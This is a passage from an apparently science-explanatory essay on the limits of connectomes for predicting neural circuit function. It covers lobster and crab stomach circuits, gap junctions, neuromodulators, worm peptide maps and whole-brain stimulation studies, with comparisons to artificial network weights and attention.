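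In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder tested how precisely the circuit's properties must be set to produce this rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons (a combined AB/PD pacemaker, one LP and one PY) and seven synapses. From a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons with different channels, they chose five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs. Each synapse could have a conductance of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS, and the three synapses onto PY could also have 1 nS. They simulated all $5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$ combinations.

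In 4,047,375 of these circuits (20%), all three neurons burst in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total), all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobster average.

In the simulations, one wiring diagram can produce many behaviours. Prinz and colleagues give five example circuits with identical synapses and different neurons. In one, LP fires steadily while the other cells are silent. In another, PY bursts only on every second cycle, and in a third, PY fires before LP. Only one has a normal rhythm. Five circuits with identical neurons and different synaptic strengths show the same range of behaviours. A conductance of 0 amounts to a missing synapse, so only 4.8 million of the 20 million circuits have the complete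 wiring diagram. This doesn't affect the comparison between the circuits with identical synapses, since they all have the same wiring diagram.

Some failures were easy to explain. For instance, PY fired before LP when the pacemaker inhibited LP mainly through a slow synapse and PY mainly through a fast one, because PY then recovered sooner. Many other failures had no obvious explanation, even though every number in the model was known. Knowing that a synapse is inhibitory is also not enough to predict its effect. One PY model was silent until the pacemaker inhibited it, and then fired indefinitely.

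Many sets of parameters can also produce the same behaviour. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with nearly identical rhythms, although all the conductances they compare differ at least threefold. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a realistic rhythm. Searching for circuits within 10% of a chosen rhythm on all 15 features, Prinz and colleagues found 534 matches for a fast rhythm, 633 for a medium one and 207 for a slow one. Within each group, most synapses still ranged from 0 to 100 nS. The synapse from LP to PY was an exception, exceeding 3 nS in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits. It is also weak in real animals.

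This helps the animal, which does not need to set each conductance precisely, but makes the modeller's job harder. Fitting a model to a recorded rhythm would yield one of many possible solutions, which may not be the one the animal has.

It is unclear how many of these parameter combinations occur in real animals. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show that real circuits have such different parameters. A simulation can only show that a combination would work. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements in which the same neuron's channel conductances differed severalfold between animals. But they also acknowledge that real circuits must keep working as neuromodulators change them, which might rule out many of the 452,516 combinations.

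A later project used 100 models of the same circuit with different parameters and similar output. Its main finding is its title, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. If this holds for other circuits, it is a problem for connectomics, because synapse counts and sizes give a rough idea of synaptic strength but give no information about intrinsic conductances, which would matter more.

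### From the crab to a general argument

Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, describe an experiment that shows the same dependence in living cells. Researchers used a computer to measure the voltages of two crab neurons with no synapses between them and to inject the currents that inhibitory synapses would have produced. The neurons began to fire alternately. Changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount of h-current in the cells greatly changed the length of the cycle.

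In *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents in a small neural circuit*, Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025) used a similar pair to test whether recordings can supply what the wiring leaves out. They trained a model that was partly an artificial neural network on the cells' voltages and the noisy currents they had injected. The model then predicted the synaptic currents, which they had left out of the training data. This is encouraging, but the model needed recordings from the pair itself. Burghi and colleagues also warn that fitting a detailed biophysical model may produce plausible but wrong parameters, as the results of Prinz and colleagues suggest.

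Bargmann and Marder argue more generally that each wiring diagram allows many outcomes, because neurons have their own dynamics, neuromodulators change both cells and synapses, and most pairs of neurons can affect each other by several routes. By 2013, researchers had found a role in behaviour for over 60% of the worm's neuron types, but they did not know what most of the connections did.

In the worm's touch circuit, which Chalfie worked out, synapse counts were a poor guide to which connections mattered. The neuron PLM senses touch at the tail and makes 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one class, PVC, is essential for the worm's escape, and PLM contacts it through two chemical synapses and two gap junctions. For touch at the head, the crucial link is 2 of 58 synapses, both of them gap junctions.

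Another worm neuron, ADL, detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. Both sets of connections are in the wiring diagram, and context determines which one prevails.

### Current through a gap junction

The current that flows into neuron $i$ through a gap junction with neuron $j$ is

$$I = g\,(V_j - V_i)$$

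where $g$ is the conductance of the junction. If $g$ is 1 nS, $V_i$ is −60 millivolts and $V_j$ is −40, a current of 20 picoamperes flows into neuron $i$ and raises its voltage. If $V_j$ falls to −80, the same current flows out and lowers it. A gap junction therefore has no fixed sign. Multiplying out the brackets gives $gV_j - gV_i$, which amounts to a positive weight from $j$ plus an extra leak in $i$, and the reverse holds for neuron $j$.

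The extra leak matters when one neuron has junctions with several others, a common pattern in the worm. If we ignore a hub neuron's effect on its partners' voltages, a hub with a leak of 1 nS towards −60 millivolts and a 1 nS junction with an active neuron at −30 settles midway, at −45. If it also has a 1 nS junction with an inactive neuron at −60, it settles at −50, because the inactive neuron draws current away. If both partners are active, it reaches −40. *A Gap Junction Circuit Enhances Processing of Coincident Mechanosensory Inputs* (Rabinowitch, Chatzigeorgiou and Schafer, 2013) derived this effect from a simple model, then found support for it in the worm's nose-touch circuit by destroying individual cells and imaging the activity of others.

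The worm's wiring diagram does not give the conductance of its gap junctions or show whether they pass current equally well in both directions. Morrison and Young took the relative strengths of the junctions from the connectome, but they had to find the overall scale by trying different values and seeing which best fitted the recordings. Their equation lets current pass equally well both ways, although some junctions rectify, meaning that they pass current better one way than the other. Phelan and colleagues described the molecular mechanism of rectification in the fly's escape circuit in 2008.

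The third is regulation. In the bag cell neurons of sea slugs, calcium that enters the cells can weaken the current through their junctions for up to 30 minutes. A preserved specimen does not show how its junctions would have changed while the animal was alive.

### Electrical synapses in the fly

Fly connectomes leave out gap junctions, which are only 10 to 20 nanometres across. In *Anatomical distribution and functional roles of electrical synapses in Drosophila*, Ammer, Vieira and colleagues (2022) looked for them using antibodies against all eight of the fly's innexins, the proteins that form gap junctions in invertebrates. They found that three innexins appeared only in glia and that one, shakB, was widespread among neurons, especially in areas that process sensory information.

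Regions with more chemical synapses did not have more shakB. If anything, they tended weakly to have less, so a modeller could not fill in the missing junctions by assuming that they follow the known synapses. The antibodies show where the protein is, but usually not which two cells a junction joins.

Ammer and colleagues injected a dye that passes through gap junctions into VS and HS cells, large neurons that respond to motion across the fly's field of view, to identify their partners. The dye spread to other neurons from all 10 normal cells, but from none of the 8 cells in mutants without working shakB.

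Without any visual stimulus, 17 of 30 cells in the mutants also had rapid voltage oscillations, typically around 18 per second, compared with 0 of 21 in normal flies. Many mutant cells also had slow oscillations, with cycles of 20 seconds or more. Blocking the chemical input did not stop the accompanying oscillations in calcium, but blocking the cells' sodium channels did. The cells' own channels therefore produced the oscillations, which the gap junctions normally suppress. Ammer and colleagues suggest that the junctions do this by spreading electrical noise across many cells.

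VS and HS cells in the mutants responded much more weakly to moving patterns but were just as selective for direction. When Ammer and colleagues restored shakB only in the VS and HS cells, the calcium oscillations stopped but the visual responses stayed weak, so the weakness must result from missing junctions earlier in the visual system. A model based on the published wiring could predict which direction these cells prefer but still be wrong about how strongly they respond.

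Other work suggests that electrical synapses can affect what a circuit computes. Pokusaeva found that HS cells need gap junctions to process motion signals from both eyes correctly. Neurons in the circuit that controls the flight muscles must not fire in unison, and *Beyond classical connectivity*, by Schreiber, attributes this lack of synchrony to the combination of electrical connections and the way the cells generate spikes. This is surprising because researchers have traditionally associated electrical synapses with synchronizing neurons.

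### A neuron between two rhythms

Gutierrez, Timothy O'Leary and Marder published a five-neuron model in 2013 that combines gap junctions with neurons that oscillate by themselves. It is loosely based on the crab's stomach circuit. Two fast neurons, f1 and f2, inhibit each other and take turns firing. Two slow neurons, s1 and s2, do the same. The fifth neuron, the hub, has a natural frequency between those of the fast and slow neurons. Gap junctions connect it to f2 and s2, while f1 and s1 inhibit it.

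In the starting condition, the hub fires with the slow pair. Weakening the gap junctions, the inhibition onto the hub, or the inhibition within each pair can switch it to the fast rhythm. None of these changes alters the wiring diagram. Someone who saw only the hub's switch could not tell which change had caused it.

Gutierrez and Marder then varied the hub itself. They generated 143 versions that all oscillate at about 0.57 cycles per second when isolated but have different mixtures of channels, and placed each version in two circuits.

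| Inhibition onto the hub | Gap junctions | With the original hub | With the 143 other hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nS | 2 nS | The hub fires with the slow pair | Almost always the same pattern |
| 2 nS | 6 nS | All five neurons share one frequency | The hub joins the slow pair or the fast pair, all but s1 join the fast rhythm, all five share a frequency, or the pattern is irregular |

In the first circuit, the hub's channels hardly affect the overall pattern, and Gutierrez and Marder conclude that a connectome would describe the circuit adequately. It would not adequately describe the second circuit, which differs from the first only in its conductances. Whether a connectome is enough therefore depends on values it does not contain.

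Two of their other examples show how hubs with almost the same frequency can have different effects in the same circuit. One hub has 45 nS of calcium conductance and the other has 10 nS. The first has long, large voltage swings, which pull f2 and s2 into step with it through the gap junctions. This speeds up s2, and s1 falls silent because it cannot recover between the rapid bouts of inhibition. The second hub's swings barely cross the threshold, so s1 can suppress it on every other fast cycle. The hub then oscillates with the slow neurons, and all five neurons stay active.

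Making a gap junction one-way can change which neurons share a frequency. In a conference abstract, *The rectification of an electrical synapse can change the functional output*, Gutierrez and Marder (2013) made each of the hub's two gap junctions rectifying (one-way) in turn and tried both directions. With two-way junctions, the hub, f2 and s2 share one frequency if the coupling is strong enough. They still did in two of the four one-way cases, but in the other two, either the fast or the slow pair was cut off from the rest.

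Even a complete list of conductances may not determine which rhythm a circuit is producing. *Multi-Stability and Pattern-Selection in Oscillatory Networks with Fast Inhibition and Electrical Synapses* (Bem, Meyrand and colleagues, 2008) examines networks that can settle into several stable patterns with the same wiring and parameters. A brief signal can switch them from one pattern to another. Predicting what such a network will do next also requires knowing its present state.

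### The artificial unit's response

A unit's response is much easier to find out in a typical artificial network, because its activation function is written in the code and usually shared by every unit in the layer. Morrison and Young use the common function that turns negative values into zero for the chemical synapses in their worm model. This is an assumption about how worm neurons release transmitter, and it could be wrong. An artificial network with this function in its code needs no such assumption, because the code defines how its units respond.

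A unit's bias corresponds to a neuron's resting level, and the weight file lists it. A unit in an ordinary layer has no time constant, because it computes its output in one step from its current inputs. Some networks carry information from one step to the next, but their code specifies how. Gap junctions have no direct counterpart either, because a standard connection carries a signal one way and leaves the sending unit unchanged.

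Different sets of weights can also compute the same function, as in the earlier example of doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it. This is less of a problem than in the lobster, because the file records which set the network has. A neuroscientist with a recording of a normal pyloric rhythm would have 452,516 candidate circuits from the simulations of Prinz and colleagues alone.

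## Neuromodulators and signals that travel outside synapses

Even if a neuroscientist found the right one of those 452,516 circuits, its conductances would be correct only for the chemicals that surrounded the cells during the recording. More than 30 neuromodulators act on the crustacean stomach circuit alone, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*.

### Modulation as a change of constants

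Unlike fast transmitters, most neuromodulators do not open channels directly. They bind to receptors that start chemical reactions inside the cell, and these reactions alter its channels or synapses for seconds, minutes or hours. In the single-voltage equation, a transmitter's effect is one term in the sum of inputs, while a modulator changes the constants. If $m$ stands for the concentrations of all the modulators around the cells, the equation becomes

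$$\tau_i(m)\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + R_i(m) + \sum_j s_{ij}(m)\,a_{ij}(m)\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j,m) + \sum_j g_{ij}(m)\,(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

Of the circuit's own properties, only the synapse count $N_{ij}$ stays the same when $m$ changes, at least over minutes.

In the made-up circuit of neurons A, B and C, neuron C computes "A or B" with a threshold of 0.4 and "A and B" with a threshold of 1.2. A modulator that lowered C's resting level by 0.8 would have the same effect as raising its threshold from 0.4 to 1.2, so it would change C's function from "A or B" to "A and B" without changing the wiring diagram.

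In *Beyond the connectome*, Bargmann (2012) concludes that each wiring map encodes several circuits, some active and some latent at any given time. In the simulations by Prinz and colleagues, one wiring diagram fitted many possible animals. Bargmann's conclusion goes further because it means a single animal uses several circuits in turn, so measuring all its constants once would not be enough. Marder (2012) makes a similar argument in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits*, describing the connectome as a "minimal structure" from which modulators build the working circuits.

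Dopamine in crustaceans affects almost every symbol in the equation. *Dopamine*, a review of the chemical's role in circuits for movement, reports that it changes several ion currents in the pyloric circuit (and so $\tau$ and $R$), the strength of synapses ($a$) and the part of the cell where spikes start ($f$). *Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions* found that dopamine rapidly raises the conductance of gap junctions ($g$) in the ganglion that drives the crustacean heart. Serotonin made the large cells there fire out of step, but not when dopamine was also present, so the effect of one modulator can depend on another.

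Dopamine can reverse the sign of a connection ($s$). In the pyloric circuit, LP connects to PY through both an inhibitory synapse and a gap junction. The inhibition normally fades with repeated use until the gap junction dominates. Dopamine strengthens the inhibition, reduces the fading and weakens the gap junction, so LP's net effect on PY changes sign. Yet removing LP from the intact circuit still had only weak effects, so a modulator can transform one connection without changing the rhythm much.

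### Circuits that change in crabs and worms

The crab's stomach circuit produces a pyloric rhythm for filtering food and a slower gastric mill rhythm, with a cycle of about 10 seconds, for chewing it. The two LPG neurons normally fire only with the pyloric rhythm, because gap junctions connect them to its pacemaker. Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, bathed the isolated ganglion in a peptide called Gly¹-SIFamide. The LPG neurons then took part in both rhythms, alternating between long, slow bursts and their usual short, fast ones.

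The cycles of the pyloric rhythm also became shorter during LPG's slow bursts and longer during those of another neuron, IC. When Gnanabharathi and colleagues inactivated LPG by filling it with a dye and shining light on it, both effects disappeared, although IC fired as fast as before. They infer that IC slows the pacemaker by inhibiting LPG, which passes the effect on through its gap junctions. This explanation doesn't require the peptide to create any new connections.

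Removing modulators can also greatly change a circuit's activity. Gnanabharathi and colleagues cut the nerves that carry modulatory signals to the ganglion, leaving its internal wiring intact, and found no usable pyloric rhythm in 7 of 19 preparations.

Identifying the right peptide may not be enough to reproduce the natural state. In the living crab, a neuron called MCN5 releases Gly¹-SIFamide together with glutamate, which inhibits the LP neuron. The peptide alone excites LP, so researchers who applied only the peptide had to silence LP themselves. Blitz (2023), in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, warns more generally that bathing a circuit in a modulator does not always mimic its release from a neuron. Hormones in the blood are also difficult to reproduce because their mixture can change with behaviour, and few experiments have tested a complete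 natural mixture, according to *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*.

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *Neuromodulatory State and Sex Specify Alternative Behaviors through Antagonistic Synaptic Pathways*, show that sex and the activity of *npr-1*, a gene for a neuropeptide receptor, can shift the balance between the opposed chemical synapses and gap junctions of the worm neuron ADL. The pheromone that ADL detects repels ordinary hermaphrodites, attracts males, and is usually neutral to hermaphrodites with reduced *npr-1* activity. The comparison between the two kinds of hermaphrodite is more informative because they presumably have much the same wiring, whereas males have extra neurons.

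The receptor inhibits RMG, a hub neuron that shares gap junctions with ADL and several other sensory neurons. One receptor can therefore regulate a set of connections together, as *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* notes. But the original account of this hub relied partly on anatomy, and its proposal that RMG makes worms speed up in high oxygen by acting through a neuron called ASK has not held up. *Decoding a neural circuit controlling global animal state in C. elegans* reports that worms still changed speed with oxygen after the researchers destroyed ASK or reduced its activity.

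A worm's surroundings can also change its response without any mutation. Worms normally avoid a different pheromone, osas#9, but they suppress this avoidance when an extract of the bacteria they eat is present. Muirhead, Guerra and colleagues (2025) found in *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* that the suppression depends on signals from ADF and NSM, two types of neuron that make serotonin. At high salt concentrations, the salt-sensing neuron ASE releases a peptide that recruits AWC, which normally detects smells, according to *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*.

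### Matching senders to receivers

Biologists can map signals that bypass synapses by linking each neuron that makes a chemical to every neuron that has a receptor for it.

Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mapped links from neurons that release the monoamines serotonin, dopamine, octopamine and tyramine (a family of small modulators) to neurons with receptors for them. They identified senders by the genes for making or transporting each monoamine, and receivers mostly from published experiments in which a fluorescent marker lights up cells that use a receptor gene. They set no limit on distance, because dopamine and serotonin can act on cells at the other end of the worm. The map has 1,940 links from 18 releasing neurons, and 96% of the links join cells with no synapse or gap junction between them.

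For tyramine, such a map differs greatly from the wiring. The two neurons that release tyramine, both called RIM, synapse onto 20 neurons. A tyramine receptor is found in 114 neurons, but only 7 of them are among those 20. The other 13 synaptic partners may respond to another transmitter that RIM releases. Dopamine neurons also synapse onto cells with no known dopamine receptor, but that explanation is harder to apply to them because they have no known fast transmitter. Bentley and colleagues suggest that these synapses might use peptides, that the receptors might have gone undetected, or that some of the synapses seen under the microscope might not work.

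The same project included a partial peptide map, with 7,035 links from only 12 receptors. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a much larger one in three steps:

1. They took the results of a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide–receptor combinations and kept those in which a low concentration of the peptide (at most 500 nanomolar) produced half the maximum response. This left 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes.
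2. They used measurements of gene activity to find which neurons have each gene switched on. To choose a cutoff, they compared these measurements with fluorescent markers for 17 peptide genes and 9 receptor genes, and settled on the strictest option.
3. They restricted how far a peptide could travel. A short-range version links neurons only if their branches run in the same bundle, and a mid-range version links those with branches in the same region of the body, such as the head.

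They also considered allowing signals only between neurons in physical contact, but gene activity data suggested this limit was too strict. Of 23 receptors with a single, exclusive peptide partner, 21 were expressed in at least one neuron that did not touch any neuron making the peptide. Unless those receptors are idle, the peptides must travel further than the neighbouring cell.

The density of a map is the number of links divided by the number of possible links. With 302 neurons and two directions for each pair, 302 × 301 = 90,902 links are possible. Multiplying this number by the densities that Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues report gives the approximate numbers of links below.

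| Map | Density | Approximate number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% | 2,300 |
| Monoamines | 2.4% | 2,100 |
| Peptides, short range | 34% | 31,000 |
| Peptides, mid range | 44% | 40,000 |

Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a synaptic and a peptide link, which is about 5% of the short-range peptide links and roughly two-thirds of the synaptic ones. Most peptide signalling would therefore take place outside the wiring diagram, although most synaptically connected pairs could also signal through peptides.

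The peptide map also connects cells that look isolated in the wiring diagram. The worm dies without its two CAN neurons, which might seem unimportant from the connectome alone because they have no chemical synapses. The map gives them many incoming and outgoing peptide links. Six other neurons have more short-range peptide links than any of the 11 neurons at the core of the synaptic network, and biologists know little about what several of these six do.

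### Possible signals

The rule behind the peptide map also shows what it leaves out. For neurons $i$ and $j$, with $k$ running over the 92 peptide–receptor pairs:

$$L_{ij} = d_{ij}\sum_k p_{ik}\, r_{jk}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ makes the peptide in pair $k$ and 0 otherwise, $r_{jk}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ has the receptor, and $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the two neurons are close enough. The total $L_{ij}$ is the number of different peptide–receptor pairs that could carry a signal from $i$ to $j$, and its largest value is 18. It does not measure how much peptide neuron $i$ releases, when it releases it, or what the receptor then changes in neuron $j$.

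Multiplying senders by receivers also produces many links. If 60 neurons make a peptide and 60 others have its receptor, the rule can generate 3,600 links, more than the whole synaptic map. The density comparison is therefore between contacts that people saw under a microscope and links that they inferred from gene activity. Some of the inferred links may never carry a signal. Many real links are probably missing too, because the worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors and the map includes partners for only 51 of them. For example, *DeorphaNN* describes later experiments that found a partner for the receptor NPR-34, which had responded to nothing in the original screen.

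Even a correct link has no definite sign. Some of the worm's motor neurons have both an excitatory and an inhibitory dopamine receptor, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the sign and strength of their links are largely unknown. A signal's effect also depends on its timing. When touch-sensing neurons release a peptide called FLP-20 in response to touch, the worm briefly becomes more alert, while chronic release from the same neurons contributes to long-term changes in its smell circuits. The map doesn't distinguish these cases, since it records the same peptide in the same neurons for both.

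Removing one peptide at a time does not always show which links matter. Larry Zweifel of the University of Washington says in The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome* that such an experiment might result in "literally nothing", because peptides overlap in function. Identifying these links requires recordings from living worms, including mutants that lack much of this signalling.

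### Gates and context in artificial networks

Artificial networks have no diffusing chemicals, but many contain operations in which one signal controls the effect of another. The simplest is a gating unit, which multiplies two numbers that the network has computed from its input. With the same weights, a gate of 0.9 reduces a signal of 2.0 to 1.8, and a gate of 0.1 reduces it to 0.2.

Attention, the central operation in today's chatbots, works in a similar way across a whole text. The network represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, $x_i$. To update token $i$, it takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it:

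$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_j = W_K x_j$$

$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are tables of stored weights, and $d$ is the length of the lists $q_i$ and $k_j$. The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, and each acts as a temporary connection strength from token $j$ to token $i$. With only two tokens, whose exponents are 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. A different text might reverse the exponents, which would swap the shares. In a trained chatbot, an instruction at the start of a conversation to reply in French can change everything the same weights produce afterwards.

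Bargmann's description of the connectome fits this case quite well. A network with one fixed set of weights can carry out many different computations, and its current state determines which one it performs, so someone who had the weights but not the conversation could not tell which computation was running.

The comparison does not extend to the source of the control signal. Anyone who has the weights, the code and the text can calculate every gate and every $\alpha_{ij}$, or read them out while the network runs. These values show how much information moved from one token to another, but not what the network used it for. A connectome, however, contains neither the concentrations $m$ nor the rules by which $m$ changes the constants.

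One could object that a nervous system computes its own control signals too, since neurons release the modulators. A fuller model of the worm could include each concentration as another variable:

$$T_k\frac{dm_k}{dt} = -m_k + \sum_j c_{kj}\, f(V_j)$$

Here $c_{kj}$ is the amount of modulator $k$ that neuron $j$ contributes, and $T_k$ sets how quickly the modulator clears. If we specified these values and each modulator's effect on each constant, modulation would become a kind of gating. The objection is right about nervous systems, but the two records still differ. The worm's wireless maps show which neurons could have a $c_{kj}$ above zero and which could respond, whereas an artificial network's file contains $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and its code contains the formula that uses them.

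The worm can also change its receptors. *Impairing one sensory modality enhances another by reconfiguring peptidergic signalling* found that in mutants with impaired sensation, the pheromone-sensing neuron ADL makes more of a peptide receptor called NPR-22 and releases more peptide as a result. A peptide map of an ordinary worm would therefore be partly wrong for these mutants. By contrast, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in a standard chatbot don't change during a conversation unless someone trains the network further.

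## Predicting a worm's neural activity from its wiring

The gaps in a wiring diagram would matter less if the wiring alone roughly predicted what the neurons do. *C. elegans* is the best animal for testing this because researchers have both its connectome and recordings from most of the neurons in its head.

Early comparisons of the worm's neural activity with its wiring were discouraging. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a worm with colour-coded neurons, which let researchers tell the cells apart in a recording. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that activity in such recordings did not correlate with the connectome, and that a second team replicated this result a year later. But both teams used spontaneous activity, which gives no information about connections between cells that happen to be silent.

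### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues avoided this problem by activating individual neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons contain a light-sensitive protein system and an indicator that glows more brightly when the cell is active. Each worm was awake but immobilised under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, a laser spot the size of a neuron activated one cell, usually picked at random, for up to half a second while a camera recorded the others. Across 113 worms, the team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. They measured some pairs only once and others up to 59 times.

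A pair counted as functionally connected only if the second neuron's response was large and consistent enough to stand out from recordings made without stimulation. This was true of 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%). A separate test identified pairs that reliably did not respond. Many pairs passed neither test, so the other 94% cannot all be counted as unconnected.

Eleven percent of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active. One inhibitory connection runs from SAADL to OLLR, and its sign could not be determined from the wiring data. Activating SAADL reduced OLLR's activity, which is consistent with OLL neurons making an inhibitory acetylcholine receptor.

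The wiring did have some predictive value. Pairs of neurons joined directly by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route through the wiring grew longer. Functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

### From synapse counts to predicted responses

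A synapse count describes one direct connection, while a measured response combines the effects of every route from the stimulated neuron to the responding one. Randi and colleagues therefore needed a simulation to work out what the connectome predicts. They used a model much like the single-voltage equation, with both chemical synapses and gap junctions. They set the connection strengths by scaling the average synapse counts from four connectomes. They took the signs from the gene-based predictions by Fenyves and colleagues and treated ambiguous connections as excitatory. For the remaining constants, such as those that set how quickly cells respond, they used values common in worm models. They then activated each neuron in the simulation and recorded the peak voltage change in every other neuron.

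Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured responses. To measure the overall agreement, Randi and colleagues drew the best line through zero relating each predicted response $x_k$ to the measured response $y_k$, and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - m x_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $m$ is the slope of the line and $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the average response for every pair gives 0. The connectome's predictions gave a value below zero, so they were less accurate than ignoring the wiring and guessing the average each time.

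Wrong signs and strengths could have caused this failure, so the team next fitted them to the measurements, using only the connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor. This version still used standard values for the other constants, so it does not show that the wiring itself caused the mismatch.

### Worms with less extrasynaptic signalling

The fit may also be poor because some signals bypass the wiring. To test this, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms lack a protein that helps neurons release dense-core vesicles, the sacs that carry peptides and monoamines. Ordinary synapses mostly use other vesicles and should still work.

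The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, but the agreement was still poor. If extrasynaptic signalling were the main reason for the mismatch, the improvement should have been larger, so errors in the simulation's constants probably contribute too.

Some individual cases are more convincing than the overall comparison. One is the neuron RID, which releases peptides and has few, weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that activating RID would not affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four connectomes.

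Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably unresponsive in the mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the functional connections. This is probably a lower bound, because the search misses any pair that also communicates through synapses. The signals between these pairs were about as fast as the other signals. Extrasynaptic signals can therefore act directly on a neuron within seconds or less, as well as slowly change how it responds to other inputs.

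The team also tried to predict which neurons are active together without stimulation. Synapse counts alone did badly, and the simulation did better but still fairly poorly. The measured responses gave the best predictions, especially when the researchers chose the six neurons that would drive the activity. This is somewhat expected, because a measured response already includes the sign and strength of every route, wired or not.

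These worms may also be atypical. The added genes slowed their crawling to about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that signals might travel differently in such animals.

### Fitting a model to the recordings

A year later, two of the same laboratory's members and a colleague reached a much more favourable conclusion about the wiring, using the same kind of recordings. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built a linear model, in which each neuron's next state is a weighted sum of the present activity. A model of this kind has the general form

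$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + \text{noise}$$

Here $x(t)$ lists the activity of all the neurons at time $t$, $u(t)$ indicates which neuron the laser is stimulating, and $B$ sets the laser's effect. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of neuron $j$'s influence on neuron $i$. For two different neurons, it can be non-zero only if the connectome has a synapse from $j$ to $i$. The recordings determine the signs and sizes of the weights. Each fitted weight represents the product of sign, strength per contact and synapse count, so the model does not have to assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its synapse count.

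Creamer and colleagues stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with recordings from worms they had not used for fitting. The model agreed with the measured responses 92% as well as the measurements agreed with one another. It also predicted the activity of withheld neurons from the activity of the others. The 92% figure comes from the 2024 preprint, which Leifer's *Curriculum Vitae* still listed as under peer review in 2025.

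Fitting thousands of weights can make almost any model look good, so the controls matter as much as the score. The researchers shuffled the connectome, keeping the number of connections the same, and fitted the model again. It did much worse. If only the number of adjustable weights mattered, the shuffled versions should have done equally well. Adding connections that are not in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

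Earlier work by a different group supports this. In *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* (2022), Mi, Xu and colleagues simulated the voltages of the worm's neurons and fitted the missing constants to calcium recordings. Their connectome-constrained model predicted the activity of withheld neurons significantly better than models without the constraint.

### How both results can hold

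The two scores measure different things. Randi and colleagues' $R^2$ compares predictions directly with measured responses, so noise in the measurements lowers the score. Creamer and colleagues' 92% is relative to how reproducible the responses are, and the responses varied a lot. The same neuron might respond to one stimulation and not the next, and sometimes the sign of its response changed.

A model could come close to the best possible score and still leave most of the variation unexplained. If, as a hypothetical example, the average responses in one half of the worms had a correlation of 0.5 with those in the other half, a model that did 92% as well would have a correlation of 0.46 with the measurements and explain only about 21% of the variation ($0.46^2 \approx 0.21$).

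The models also differ in their assumptions. Randi and colleagues fitted signs and strengths inside a simulation whose other constants came from earlier worm models. If those constants were wrong, there may have been no signs and strengths that could compensate. A linear model needs fewer constants and takes them from the recordings. It is probably also a reasonable approximation for this experiment, because the stimuli were weak enough to produce only modest responses.

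A model confined to the connectome can account for responses between neurons that have no synapse between them, because signals can travel through other neurons. Suppose neuron P excites Q with a weight of 0.5, and Q excites R with a weight of 0.4. Activating P by one unit changes R by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ two time steps later. Indirect routes can't explain why one model succeeded where the other failed, however, because the simulation by Randi and colleagues also included all of them.

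More worryingly, fitted weights could reproduce the effects of signals that never travelled along the wires. Suppose neuron P raises neuron R's activity by 0.3 through a peptide, and the synapses from P to neuron Q and from Q to R have no effect. A fit could still give those synapses weights of 0.6 and 0.5, whose product is also 0.3. The model would then correctly predict how R responds to P, but wrongly predict that destroying Q abolishes the response.

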